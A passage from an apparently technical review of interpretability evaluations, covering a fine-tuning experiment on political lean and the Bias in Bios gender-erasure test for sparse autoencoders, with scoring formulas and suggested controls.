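Skill is an even bigger problem in their political experiment. They fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it right-leaning, and measured how often the model leaned right on unrelated topics. The rate rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 39.7% with GRASP. But the quality of its financial advice, on a scale of 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 and 0.99, respectively. Both GRASP results are closer to the original model's, as they would be if the model had simply learned less from the data with GRASP. Comparing GRASP with an ordinary run stopped early, at the same quality of advice, would test this.

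### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Bias in Bios has become a standard test for removing features from inside a model. Researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a classifier learns to distinguish two professions, such as professor and nurse, from data in which gender is also a cue. The researchers then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how well the classifier identifies the profession. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the same test. The score is

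$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If these were 60%, 80% and 95%, the score would be 0.57. The oracle shows how much of the remaining error comes from a lack of skill.

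*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses the most extreme version, in which gender predicts profession perfectly in training. It measures how often the classifier's predictions match profession and how often they match gender on a balanced test set. The gender measurement is needed to distinguish a classifier that uses only gender from one that guesses at random. Both are 50% accurate on profession, but the first matches gender 100% of the time and the second 50%. Specialized autoencoders raised profession accuracy by 1.7% in this test.

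*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also reports both kinds of measure and worst-group accuracy. Its method kept agreement with gender near 50% and identified professions about as well as the older technique.

When profession and gender are perfectly correlated, the choice of profession over gender comes from whatever selects the features to remove, whether that is a person, a language model or a second classifier trained on gender labels. A simple control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen features. If profession accuracy rises just as much, the improvement did not come from identifying the features related to gender.
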